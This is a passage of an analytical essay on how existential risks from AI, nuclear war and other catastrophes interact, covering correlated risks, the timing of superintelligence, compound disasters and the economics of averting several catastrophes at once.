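The product rule assumes that AI catastrophe and nuclear war are independent. But bad government could make both more likely, and a nuclear war that humanity survived could change how people build AI. If safe AI would end the nuclear danger, the chance of survival also depends on when AI arrives.

### Risks with a common cause

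Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of living in a well-governed world, where the great powers cooperate and companies test AI carefully, and a 50% chance of living in a badly governed one. Within each kind of world, the two hazards are independent.

| | AI risk | Nuclear risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well governed | 5% | 1% | 94.05% |
| Badly governed | 45% | 9% | 50.05% |
| Average | 25% | 5% | 72.05% |

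Someone who knew only the average risks would multiply 75% by 95% and put the chance of survival at 71.25%. The true figure is 0.8 percentage points higher. The difference is the covariance of the two risks, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

S = (1 − a)(1 − n) + cov(a, n)

Here a and n are the average risks. The covariance is the average product of the two risks across the possible worlds (2.05%) minus a × n (1.25%).

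A positive covariance between two risks raises the chance of survival because both dangers then occur in the same worlds more often, which leaves more worlds with neither. It lowers the chance of survival for anything that fails only when many parts fail together. A commenter on Vasco Grilo's essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* recalls that a standard model of mortgage-backed securities in 2007 would have put the chance of the defaults that followed at something like 10^−200. A model can be that wrong if it underestimates how strongly defaults are correlated.

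Correlation lowers the value of removing nuclear risk. The gain in survival is

(1 − a)n − cov(a, n)

which is 2.95 points instead of the 3.75 that independence would imply. Out of 10,000 centuries, nuclear war would be fatal in 500, and 450 of those are in badly governed worlds, where AI would be fatal 45% of the time. AI would therefore destroy humanity anyway in 205 of the 500, compared with 125 if the average risks were independent. Removing AI risk also gains 0.8 points less than under independence, but that only lowers the gain from 23.75 points to 22.95. The value of the nuclear project falls by 21% and that of the AI project by 3%.

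People who know the average risks but not the correlation between them can still set limits on how much removing one risk would help. If the average risk is 25% from AI and 5% from nuclear war, removing the nuclear risk raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points if the two never coincide, and by nothing if AI would be fatal in every century in which nuclear war would be.

The effect also depends on whether a project reduces risk in well-governed or badly governed worlds. Removing one point of nuclear risk adds 0.95 points of survival in a well-governed world and 0.55 in a badly governed one. A project that removes one point in both adds 0.75 on average, the same as if the risks were independent. Correlation matters for projects that remove a fraction of the risk, because they remove the most points in badly governed worlds, where each point removed adds the least survival. A treaty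 that only cooperative governments would sign would reduce risk in well-governed worlds, where each point removed adds more. But those worlds have so little nuclear risk that eliminating all of it would add less than half a point of survival overall.

Improving government would lower both risks. Each percentage point added to the chance of a well-governed world adds 0.44 points to the chance of survival, so raising the chance of good government from 50% to 57% would improve the chance of survival slightly more than eliminating nuclear war would.

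Over many centuries, correlation can make reducing nuclear risk more valuable. Suppose the risks in each kind of world never change, and every century humanity survives is worth v. Permanently removing nuclear risk then adds 3.2v in the well-governed world and 0.2v in the badly governed one, or 1.7v on average. If every world had the average risks, removing nuclear risk would add only 0.5v. Most of the benefit comes from the well-governed world, even though its nuclear risk is only 1%, because humanity has a much longer future there.

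### How a survivable war could change AI risk

If the risks of war and AI are linked only because bad government worsens both, preventing a war does nothing to make AI safer. But a war might itself change AI risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a war between great powers would make cooperation on AI harder and could increase the competition to build it first.

Let w be the chance of a nuclear war that humanity survives, and n the chance of one that it doesn't. AI arrives later and carries a risk of a0 if there has been no war and a1 if there has. The chance of survival is

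S = (1 − n − w)(1 − a0) + w(1 − a1)

Preventing both kinds of war would raise this to 1 − a0, a gain of

n(1 − a0) + w(a1 − a0)

The part before the plus sign is the direct benefit of preventing extinction by nuclear war. The rest is the indirect benefit of keeping AI risk at its peacetime level.

Ord's estimates give roughly 0.1% for n and 5% for w. Suppose, for illustration, that a war would raise AI risk from 20% to 30%. Preventing nuclear war would then raise the probability of survival by 0.08 percentage points directly and by 0.5 points through its effect on AI risk, so the indirect effect would make up about six-sevenths of the benefit.

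A simple product model would leave out this benefit even if it gave the correct survival probability. In the example, average AI risk is about 20.5%, because there is a 5% chance of a war that raises it. Multiplying 79.5% by 99.9% gives the correct survival probability of 79.4%. But someone who then set nuclear risk to zero and left AI risk at 20.5% would conclude that preventing nuclear war adds only 0.08 percentage points. To value prevention properly, an evaluator has to estimate what AI risk would be without the war.

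The indirect benefit exceeds the direct one if a survivable war would raise AI risk by more than 1.6 points.

| AI risk after a survivable war | Direct benefit of preventing war | Indirect benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.08 points | −0.25 points | −0.17 points |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 21.6% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

In the first row's example, a nuclear war that destroyed chip factories and data centres would delay AI. If safety research lowered AI risk by one percentage point a year, a five-year delay with no other effects would reduce that risk from 20% to 15%. Preventing the war would then lower humanity's chance of survival instead of raising it.

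That would be a terrible reason to tolerate nuclear war, which could kill billions of people whose deaths the model doesn't count. The assumption behind it is also doubtful, because a war that stopped AI development for five years would probably stop much of the safety research too, and frightened governments might then build AI with less care. But the example shows that we have to compare the effects of delay with those of worse relations between states before we can assume the indirect benefit is positive.

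Only wars that come before AI can have these effects. If AI arrives in twenty years and the risk of war is spread evenly over the century, preventing war before then has a direct benefit of about 0.016 points and an indirect benefit of about 0.1 points.

The indirect effect also changes the ranking of nuclear projects. Emergency food supplies might let humanity survive every nuclear war that would otherwise be fatal, but the survivors would still face the 30% AI risk. The gain from the food supplies would be 0.07 points, about an eighth of the gain from preventing the wars, though it would be larger if better-fed survivors also managed AI more safely.

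### Is most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons indirect?

In the discussion of Grilo's essay, Carl Shulman, who made the cost-benefit case for government spending with Thornley, agreed that direct extinction should not be the main reason to worry about nuclear war, and thought Ord's estimate was too high. But he argued that asking whether current arsenals could cause extinction misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons.

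Shulman gave the example of a war that largely destroyed the economies of Russia and the NATO countries and left China dominant just as someone was about to build very powerful AI. He thought this could greatly change the chance of permanent totalitarianism. An all-out war could also lead a state to release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons while disrupting everyone else's defences against them.

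Grilo replied that there had been little research on how much it matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds powerful AI first, or on how likely either is to lock in its values permanently. He said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing such a lock-in this century was below one in 100 million. If the chance of a full-scale war is 5%, this means that such a war would raise the chance of a lock-in by less than one in five million. That is a very confident guess given how little research he says there is.

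Grilo's other, stronger objection was that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the projects that best reduce the immediate damage of nuclear war were also the best ways to reduce its effects on AI. A funder worried about totalitarianism might do better to work on it directly. Shulman largely accepted the practical conclusion. He had favoured giving nuclear projects that don't involve AI less than 1% as much additional money as AI projects, because he thought AI risks were larger, nearer and more neglected. He added that a nuclear project good enough to compete on its benefits to future generations would probably also look excellent judged by the lives it saved today.

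The disagreement is therefore mostly about a1 − a0, which matters more if the direct risk is very low. Grilo puts the annual chance that nuclear war causes extinction at about six in a trillion. If he is right, preventing nuclear war has almost no direct benefit, and even a tiny effect on AI risk would exceed it.

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares work on AI safety with research on foods that need little sunlight, which could feed people through a nuclear winter. One of its two models assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's future potential by between 1% and 90%, and the other assumes between 5% and 10%. The distributions imply average losses of about 24% and 7%. At a 5% chance of war, the expected loss is 1.2% of humanity's potential in the first model and 0.36% in the second,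 both well above Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe.

These figures don't settle the argument. A comment on 80,000 Hours' *nuclear weapons problem profile* notes that lost potential can include slightly worse values locked into AI, which is less than an existential catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues work on resilient foods themselves. They mention that AI could lock in the worse values left by a war, but their calculations treat the food and AI models as independent and so don't estimate how much a war would change AI risk.

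A commenter on an earlier essay, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, raised a similar objection, that survivors might permanently lose industrial technology and with it the ability to deflect asteroids, but thought this fairly unlikely. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, warned that future arsenals could be far more dangerous than the 14,000 weapons of the time. The world had more than 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War and is now rich enough to build many more. If AI greatly accelerated economic growth, states could afford even larger arsenals, so AI could increase nuclear risk as well as being affected by it.

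### When does delaying AI help?

Suppose humanity runs a nuclear risk every year until AI arrives. It then runs the AI risk once, and if it survives, AI ends the nuclear danger. If h is the yearly nuclear risk and A(T) is the risk from AI that arrives in year T, the chance of survival is

S = e^(−hT) × (1 − A(T))

Waiting one more year lowers the chance of escaping nuclear war by a proportion h. It also raises the chance of surviving AI, by a proportion equal to the fall in AI risk divided by that chance. Delay therefore helps as long as

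(yearly fall in AI risk) / (1 − AI risk) > yearly nuclear risk

If AI risk is 20% and falls by one percentage point a year, the left side is 1/80, or 1.25%. Ord's nuclear risk of 0.1% per century is about 0.001% a year, so the benefit of waiting is more than a thousand times the added nuclear risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) attributes the same rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

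AI risk probably won't keep falling by the same number of percentage points each year. If it falls by a constant fraction instead, the benefit of waiting another year shrinks until it equals the harm. For an initial AI risk of 20%, the next table shows how long humanity should wait and how much AI risk it should then accept.

| Yearly risk that AI would end | AI risk falls by 10% a year | AI risk falls by 2% a year |
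|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Wait 76 years, accept 0.01% | Wait 300 years, accept 0.05% |
| 0.01% | Wait 53 years, accept 0.1% | Wait 185 years, accept 0.5% |
| 0.1% | Wait 30 years, accept 1% | Wait 72 years, accept 4.8% |
| 1% | Wait 8 years, accept 9.1% | Don't wait, accept 20% |

The estimates of nuclear extinction risk fall in the top two rows, so nuclear war alone gives almost no reason to hurry. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would be a reason to hurry, but hardly anyone thinks the risk from nuclear war is that high.

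Nuclear war is much more likely to destroy a particular country than to cause extinction, so a government that cares only about its own country's survival may accept more AI risk than suits humanity as a whole. If it put the nuclear risk to its country at 1% a year, it would accept a 9.1% AI risk. If arms control lowered the nuclear risk to 0.1% a year, it would wait another 22 years and accept only a 1% AI risk. Reducing the fear of nuclear war could therefore make AI safer even if no war would have happened.

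The rule also assumes that AI ends nuclear risk. If AI left nuclear risk unchanged, humanity would face the same risk whether AI came early or late, so delay would add none. Each year of delay adds the yearly nuclear risk before AI minus the yearly risk after it. If AI would make nuclear war more likely, this difference is negative, and delay helps even if AI safety makes no progress.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* applies similar reasoning to all the other hazards. It starts from the guess that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have carried a 50% existential risk, and that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. It uses Ord's estimates to put the combined risk from nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters at about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly fall in AI risk.

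New technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. The same essay combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangerous inventions into a risk of about 8% over the century. Because this is close to Ord's 10% for AI, it concludes that delay might raise or lower total risk. But whether delay helps depends more on how fast AI risk falls than on how large it is. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% risk is less than 0.1% a year, so a fall in AI risk of one percentage point a year would easily justify waiting. If research could not reduce AI risk, there would be no reason to wait, even if that risk were 50%.

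The fall of one point a year is only a guess. Delay gives researchers time, but according to the essay, more groups, including some without safety teams, could afford to build superintelligence if computer hardware kept improving during the delay. That could cancel part of the yearly fall or even turn it into a rise.

### Why Bostrom recommends shorter delays

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. For them, the main harm from delaying superintelligence is ordinary death. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy even if it had almost a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

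Being able to wait for safer AI makes such gambles less attractive, but Bostrom still finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. An average remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% yearly risk of death, about 2,500 times Ord's estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year, a person with Bostrom's life expectancies should accept it once it reaches about 19%. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and whose only other worry was nuclear war, would wait until it reached 0.01%.

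People who agree on every risk can therefore disagree by decades about when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom left an analysis that counts future generations to later work, which he said in a note on the paper "might never get done". The paper does mention his 2003 argument that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk.

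The best time to pause may be just before launch. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the system they intend to deploy, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore often recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years. He also warns that systems close to this level could make the world more dangerous, for example by raising the stakes between rival states enough to cause a major war. In his model, doubling the death rate at that point shortens the best pause only modestly.

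Gan compares the costs and benefits of a pause month by month. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A pause stops the danger from training stronger models but not the danger from the current one. The value of a short pause, per month, is

(safety knowledge gained) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard from the current model)

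At the start, a month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger comes later. After about 16 months, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for a pause to make safer. Adding Ord's nuclear risk would change these results by less than 0.0001 percentage points a month.

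In Gan's scenario, pausing early is therefore better, while Bostrom often favours pausing late. The disagreement is mainly about how useful early safety research is for later systems. If stronger models made research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start a one-year pause in Gan's scenario would move from the beginning to the ninth month.

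### Which danger should come first?

If superintelligence came before other dangerous inventions and went well, it could help people deal with them. Suppose AI risk is 10% now and the other inventions carry a total risk of 8%. Building AI first gives humanity a 90% chance of survival if AI then removes the other risks. Facing the other inventions first gives a 92% chance of surviving to build AI, so this order is better only if the wait lowers AI risk to less than about 2.2%. If AI risk fell by one percentage point a year, that would take about eight years. The case for building AI first therefore depends on most of the other danger arriving within those eight years.

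People could also change the order by slowing the other dangerous technologies instead of hurrying AI. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means delaying inventions that increase existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Slowing all technology would probably go too far, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimises cumulative risk is typically positive and may well be high.

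*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives examples of dangers that arise too early for superintelligence to help and of others that people could postpone. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country and later control the superintelligence, so that nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. By contrast, states could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until they had used superintelligence to help decide how to govern space.

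### Disasters that are fatal only in combination

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Deogin (2022) objects to treating existential risks as nearly separate items. Catastrophes depend on the hazard, on how vulnerable and exposed people are, and on how they respond. For someone with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Asking only which hazard is largest leaves out other ways to make people safer.

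Deogin imagines a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments cut transport to stop it, and the lack of transport combines with climate change to cause famine. If neither the pandemic nor climate change would have destroyed civilisation alone, it makes little sense to call either one the direct cause of its destruction.

The chance of surviving two hazards in sequence is always the chance of surviving the earlier one multiplied by the chance of surviving the later one, given everything that has happened by then. This holds however strongly the hazards affect each other, so a model can still multiply survival probabilities, but it should not use the same AI risk after a nuclear war as after a century of peace.

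A list of separate existential risks leaves out combinations of disasters that humanity would survive individually. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening, a severe pandemic has a 10% chance, and there is a 20% chance that humanity would end if both happened. If the war and the pandemic are independent, the combination adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. If war raises the chance of the pandemic to 50%, the combination adds 0.5 points, several times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. A list of each disaster's chance of causing extinction alone would show zero for both.

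Such combinations also change how much credit each project deserves. Preventing either the war or the pandemic would remove the entire 0.5 points of risk, so the two contributions add up to a full point, twice the actual risk. When hazards are independent and each is fatal alone, the separate contributions add up to less than the total risk.

A hostile AI that killed everyone by starting a nuclear war would cause a similar problem, since the deaths could count towards either risk. Removing the nuclear weapons would save humanity only if the AI had no other way to kill everyone.

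Deogin's criticism is strongest against the data these models use. Ten hazards form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, even ignoring the order in which they strike. Forecasters have published estimates for many single hazards but very few for combinations. Deogin also argues that the world is too complex for anyone to predict the thresholds at which a local failure becomes a global one, so more surveys might not supply the missing estimates.

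Deogin describes an alternative, which is to avoid conditions that might be dangerous and make society more resilient in general. This could help against combinations of risks that nobody has foreseen, but it doesn't tell a funder how much to spend. Deogin concedes that setting priorities this way is hard and that sometimes every option is risky. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, which Deogin studies, could both reduce existential risk and add to it.

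A funder can often make progress by asking how strong an interaction would have to be to change a decision. Someone who can't precisely estimate how a nuclear war would affect AI risk may still be fairly sure whether the effect exceeds the 1.6-point threshold.

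## Can a second risk make it more valuable to avert the first?

A second risk can make it more valuable to avert the first if the second catastrophe would leave survivors poorer. If both hazards could end humanity, each lowers the value of averting the other, because there might be nobody left to benefit. But survivors who have lost half their income can less easily afford another loss. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found that a society facing several such threats should sometimes choose not to avert a catastrophe that looks well worth averting.

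### Catastrophes that make people poorer

The economists Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove the threat. This share depends on relative risk aversion, η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call γ. A dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much if η is 1, four times as much if η is 2, and eight times as much if η is 3. Economists in finance and macroeconomics usually put η between 2 and 5.

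Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later date. Suppose a climate disaster and a nuclear attack will both happen at the later date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. With η at 2, welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, which gives −1 at normal consumption, −2 at half and −4 at a quarter. The negative values are not a problem because only comparisons matter.

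If the nuclear attack were the only threat, total welfare over the two dates would be −3 with the attack and −2 without it. People would give up as much as 33% of consumption at both dates to avert the attack, because giving up that much lowers welfare from −2 to −3. If the climate disaster is also coming, total welfare is −5 when both happen and −3 when only one does. Averting the attack is then worth more, 40% of consumption, because giving up that much lowers welfare from −3 to −5.

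By the same method, averting both is worth 60%, less than twice 40%, because someone who has already given up 40% of their consumption finds any further sacrifice more painful.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption.

| Catastrophes averted | Total welfare after paying |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its benefit of 40% exceeds its cost of 35%, but society does best by carrying out only one. Once it has averted the climate disaster, the nuclear attack is the only threat left, and the value of averting that falls back to 33%, which is less than the cost. Economists call such projects substitutes, because each makes the other less valuable. Projects that remove extinction risks are complements, meaning that each raises the value of the other.

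A second threat raises willingness to pay to avert the first only if η is above 1. If a climate disaster has already halved consumption, the nuclear attack destroys half as much consumption, but each unit lost reduces welfare 2^η times as much. The welfare loss from the attack is therefore 2^(η−1) times what it would be without the climate disaster. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and below 1 the second threat makes averting the first less valuable. The next table repeats the example for other values of η.

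| Risk aversion η | Worth of averting the attack if it is the only threat | Worth of averting the attack if the climate disaster is also coming | Worth of averting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 37% | 46% | 66% |

The increase also requires that people can pay while they are still rich. If they could pay only at the later date, averting the attack would be worth 50% of their consumption at that date, with or without the climate disaster, because the disaster would make the attack and the payment more painful by the same proportion.

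### Benefits add, costs multiply

In the full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can happen repeatedly, and each one permanently removes a random share of consumption. To choose between projects, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay (w) and cost (τ), both measured as shares of consumption, into changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

At η = 2, for example, giving up a third of consumption makes welfare 50% worse, so K is 0.5. In these units, as they put it, "benefits add, costs multiply". Society should choose the set of projects with the highest score, where the score is

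(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

and doing nothing scores 1. If society is going to carry out project 1 anyway, adding project 2 raises the score only if

B2/K2 > 1 + B1

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require only that B2/K2 be above 1. Here, the hurdle for project 2 rises with the value of project 1. Suppose that η is 3, averting the first catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption, and averting the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. B1 is then 5.25, so the hurdle is 6.25, but B2/K2 is only about 2.4. Society should therefore avert only the first catastrophe, even though averting the second is worth twice what it costs.

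The best set of catastrophes to avert can even leave out the most serious one. Another example has three threats and an η of 2. Averting the worst threat is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either of the two milder ones is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One milder one | 1.28 |
| The worst one | 1.33 |
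| All three | 1.37 |
| The worst one and one milder one | 1.39 |
| Both milder ones | 1.41 |

A government that dealt with the worst catastrophe first and then worked down the list would avert that one and one of the two milder ones, and stop at 1.39. It would do better to avert only the two milder ones. Once both are averted, averting the worst catastrophe is justified only if its ratio of benefit to cost is at least 2.2, and its ratio is 2.

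Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real threats, with inputs they call rough and partly speculative. At η = 2, society should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At η = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but very severe, and accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

Background risk can also matter a lot with their inputs. They assume that a nuclear terrorist attack happens every 25 years on average and cuts consumption by about 6%. At η = 2, averting such attacks is worth 8.6% of consumption with the other six threats present, and their formulas imply that it would be worth 6.3% without them. At η = 4, the other six threats raise the value from 3.7% to 14.1%.

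These interactions are large because the projects are large. If all the benefits and costs together are a small share of consumption, the ordinary test works well. Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme would cost at most $40 billion a year, little more than a thousandth of American output, so paying for it would hardly affect what the country could spend on anything else. The interactions also depend on measuring costs and benefits as shares of the level of consumption. A referee pointed out to Martin and Pindyck that the projects would not interact at all if both costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption instead.

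### Catastrophes that kill

The seven-threat exercise used a rough multiplier to convert deaths into lost consumption. Martin and Pindyck modelled deaths directly in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (working paper 2019, journal article 2021). Their model has two kinds of catastrophe. A pandemic kills a random share of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, roughly as the 1918 influenza did. An economic collapse cuts everyone's consumption but kills nobody.

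To compare the two, they use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. They set it at 7 times a person's lifetime consumption, within the range of estimates from 3 to 10. At η = 2, a death then counts the same as cutting a living person's consumption by about 88%.

In the cautious scenario, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, and an economic contraction occurs every 13 years and removes about 12% of consumption. With η at 3, averting pandemics is worth about 10% of consumption and averting contractions about 23%. If pandemics are twice as frequent, and contractions are smaller but much more common, these values rise to 18% and 31%.

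Each threat makes averting the other more valuable. Averting pandemics would be worth about a third less if the economy never contracted, and averting contractions would be worth 13% to 17% less without pandemics. Even 5% to 10% of American consumption was around $1 trillion in 2018, far more than studies suggest it would cost to greatly reduce pandemic risk.

These figures depend on the value assigned to a life. Martin and Pindyck point out that the value they use makes the American population worth about four times the country's output over the next 40 years, so it overstates what society could pay to prevent mass deaths. Valuing a life at 3 times lifetime consumption instead of 7 roughly halves the value of averting pandemics.

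The large figures make the interaction between the two threats look more secure than it is. If the economy contracts by half, a life valued at seven times lifetime consumption is worth half as many dollars. But at η = 3 each dollar is worth eight times as much, so a death counts as four times the loss of welfare. This is why contractions make averting pandemics more valuable in the model. It also implies that dying is a greater loss for the poor than for the rich, whereas the more usual assumption is that wealth makes life better and therefore worse to lose. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge in a footnote that the evidence on how the value of a life rises with income fits badly with an η above 1.

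Pandemics make averting contractions more valuable for a different reason. The welfare formula counts the dead as people who still receive a small fraction of normal consumption, which Martin and Pindyck interpret as what the dead pass on to others. That fraction is one eighth when η = 2. A contraction badly hurts people at that level of consumption, so more deaths make it more valuable to avert contractions. If the formula left out the dead, the threat of pandemics would slightly lower that value. The formula is a reasonable shortcut for a disease that kills 4% of people, but it would be badly wrong for extinction because it would treat a world with no people as a world of very poor people.

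### One person with several possible causes of death

People also face competing risks in their own lives, and health economists have studied whether protecting someone from one disease makes it more or less worthwhile to protect them from others. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue that vaccinating people against one disease achieves more than its direct effect. For example, there is little point in protecting a child from malaria if measles will probably kill the child first. Once a vaccine removes the risk of measles, precautions against malaria are more worthwhile and people take more of them.

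The evidence comes from the United Nations' Expanded Programme on Immunization. Dow, Holmes and colleagues (1995) studied vaccination against tetanus in newborn babies in *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) report in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that the programme also affected causes of death that had no medical link to the diseases it targeted. They attribute this to changes in behaviour. An evaluation that counted only tetanus deaths would therefore have underestimated the vaccine's benefit.

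Part of their theory is that people try to even out their risks, so that no cause of death is much more immediate than the rest. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, showed that this holds only if people know when each disease would kill them. Someone certain to die of heart disease at 70 gains nothing by postponing a fatal cancer from 75 to 80. But if two diseases each carry a constant 2% risk of death a year, the hazard rates add to 4% and life expectancy is 25 years. Halving one risk alone raises it to about 33 years, and halving both raises it to 50. The second cut adds about 17 years, twice as many as the first, so the cuts are still complements when measured in years of life.

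Reductions in two risks may not be complements in what people choose to buy. In Chang's model, a person has a fixed amount of wealth to spread over their lifetime. Living longer leaves less to spend each year, which makes money more valuable and extra years less enjoyable. For one common form of utility, halving the total hazard rate quadruples the years gained from a further small cut but only doubles what the person would pay for it. If the gain in years does not outweigh the shortage of money, someone protected from one disease may spend less on avoiding another.

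### The "dead anyway" effect

A high risk of death can also make people willing to pay more for safety, because they have less use for their money. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. They illustrate it with a game of Russian roulette, in which a rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun than to remove the only bullet, although most people would do the opposite. A player who removes one of four bullets still has a one-in-two chance of dying, in which case the money would have been worth less to them. Removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival by half, from 2/6 to 3/6, while removing the only bullet raises it by a fifth, from 5/6 to 1.

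An opposing effect limits how much people pay to avert a risk. A town might spend $1 million to remove a danger expected to kill 0.1 residents, but few people who faced that whole 10% risk alone would pay that much, because doing so would leave them poor. Pratt and Zeckhauser find that either effect can be larger.

In the roulette example, the player pays to reduce the same risk that makes the money less useful. A separate background risk has a different effect. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that under reasonable assumptions, background mortality lowers what people will pay to reduce another risk of death. The reduction can be substantial if the background risk is large but is negligible if it is small. They found the same for background financial risk, whereas Martin and Pindyck found the opposite for economic contractions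 and pandemics.

A short calculation shows how the "dead anyway" effect and the result for background mortality fit together. Suppose a person can pay to reduce a small risk of death and also has a background risk b of dying from something else. The reduction helps only if the person survives the background risk, so its benefit shrinks to 1 − b of what it was. But the payment also costs less, because with probability b the person would have been dead and had less use for the money. If a dollar is worth a fraction k as much to someone who dies as to someone who lives, willingness to pay is multiplied by

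(1 − b) / (1 − b + kb)

| Background risk of death | Money is worthless to the dead (k = 0) | Worth half as much (k = 0.5) | Worth just as much (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

If money is worthless to the dead, background risk has no effect on willingness to pay for safety, because it reduces the benefit of safety and the value of money by the same proportion. For the same reason, AI risk doesn't change the proportional gain in survival from a nuclear project. If people care about what they leave behind, money keeps some value after death (k is above zero), and background risk lowers willingness to pay, very little when the risk is 1% and a lot when it is 50%.

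Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, showed that k can even be above 1. A parent who earns most of the family's income and cannot buy life insurance may value a dollar more if they die than if they survive, because the children would then need it badly. For such a person, the "dead anyway" effect is reversed. This might help explain why people in a survey by Smith and Desvousges usually offered more for a reduction in risk when their starting risk was lower.

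Pratt and Zeckhauser do not think governments should act on the "dead anyway" effect. A dying patient may rationally spend everything on a small chance of a cure, but taxes come mostly from people who will live and have other uses for the money. If everyone is equally rich, a government should buy the same reduction in risk per dollar for everyone. This reasoning is weaker for extinction, which would kill the taxpayers too. A society that expected to end within decades would have less reason to save for pensions or build railways, and could sensibly spend more of that money on survival.

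### A rule for the sign

In all these cases, a second catastrophe matters through what it does to the benefit of averting the first. Let p be the chance that the second catastrophe happens. Let G0 be the benefit of averting the first if the second doesn't happen, and G1 the benefit if it does. The expected benefit is

(1 − p)G0 + pG1

so the second risk raises the value of averting the first if G1 is larger than G0, and lowers it if G1 is smaller. If the second catastrophe ends humanity before the first would have struck, G1 is zero. If it halves consumption, and the first catastrophe would halve what remained, G1 is 2^(η−1) times G0.

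Willingness to pay also depends on how much people need the money. The second catastrophe raises willingness to pay only if it increases the benefit of averting the first by a larger proportion than it increases the average value of the dollars given up. This can happen even though survivors will be short of money, because people who pay before the catastrophe need the money less.

| Second catastrophe | First catastrophe | Lives saved by averting the first | Willingness to pay to avert the first |
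|---|---|---|---|
| Ends humanity | Any that would come later | Fewer | Falls if people would otherwise spend the money soon, and stays the same if they would spend it only after the danger |
| Makes survivors poorer | Destroys a share of consumption | None to count | Rises if η is above 1 and people can pay early |
| Makes survivors poorer | Kills people | The same number | Rises in Martin and Pindyck's model, falls in Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's |
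| Kills part of the population | Kills people | Fewer | Usually falls if people care about their heirs |

The first row covers choices such as whether to fund a nuclear project or a vaccination programme. A high AI risk weakens the case for choosing nuclear work over spending that brings benefits soon, but it hardly affects the comparison with spending that brings benefits only after the danger has passed.

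### Where nuclear war and AI fit

If both hazards would end humanity, only the first row applies, and neither hazard makes it more valuable to avert the other. Martin and Pindyck's advice to avert some catastrophes and accept others does not hold here. In their model, the hurdle for a project rises because benefits add while costs multiply. When each hazard is fatal, the benefits multiply too, because removing one hazard raises the chance of survival by the same proportion whether or not society has removed the other. As long as the costs are small, the second project faces no higher hurdle.

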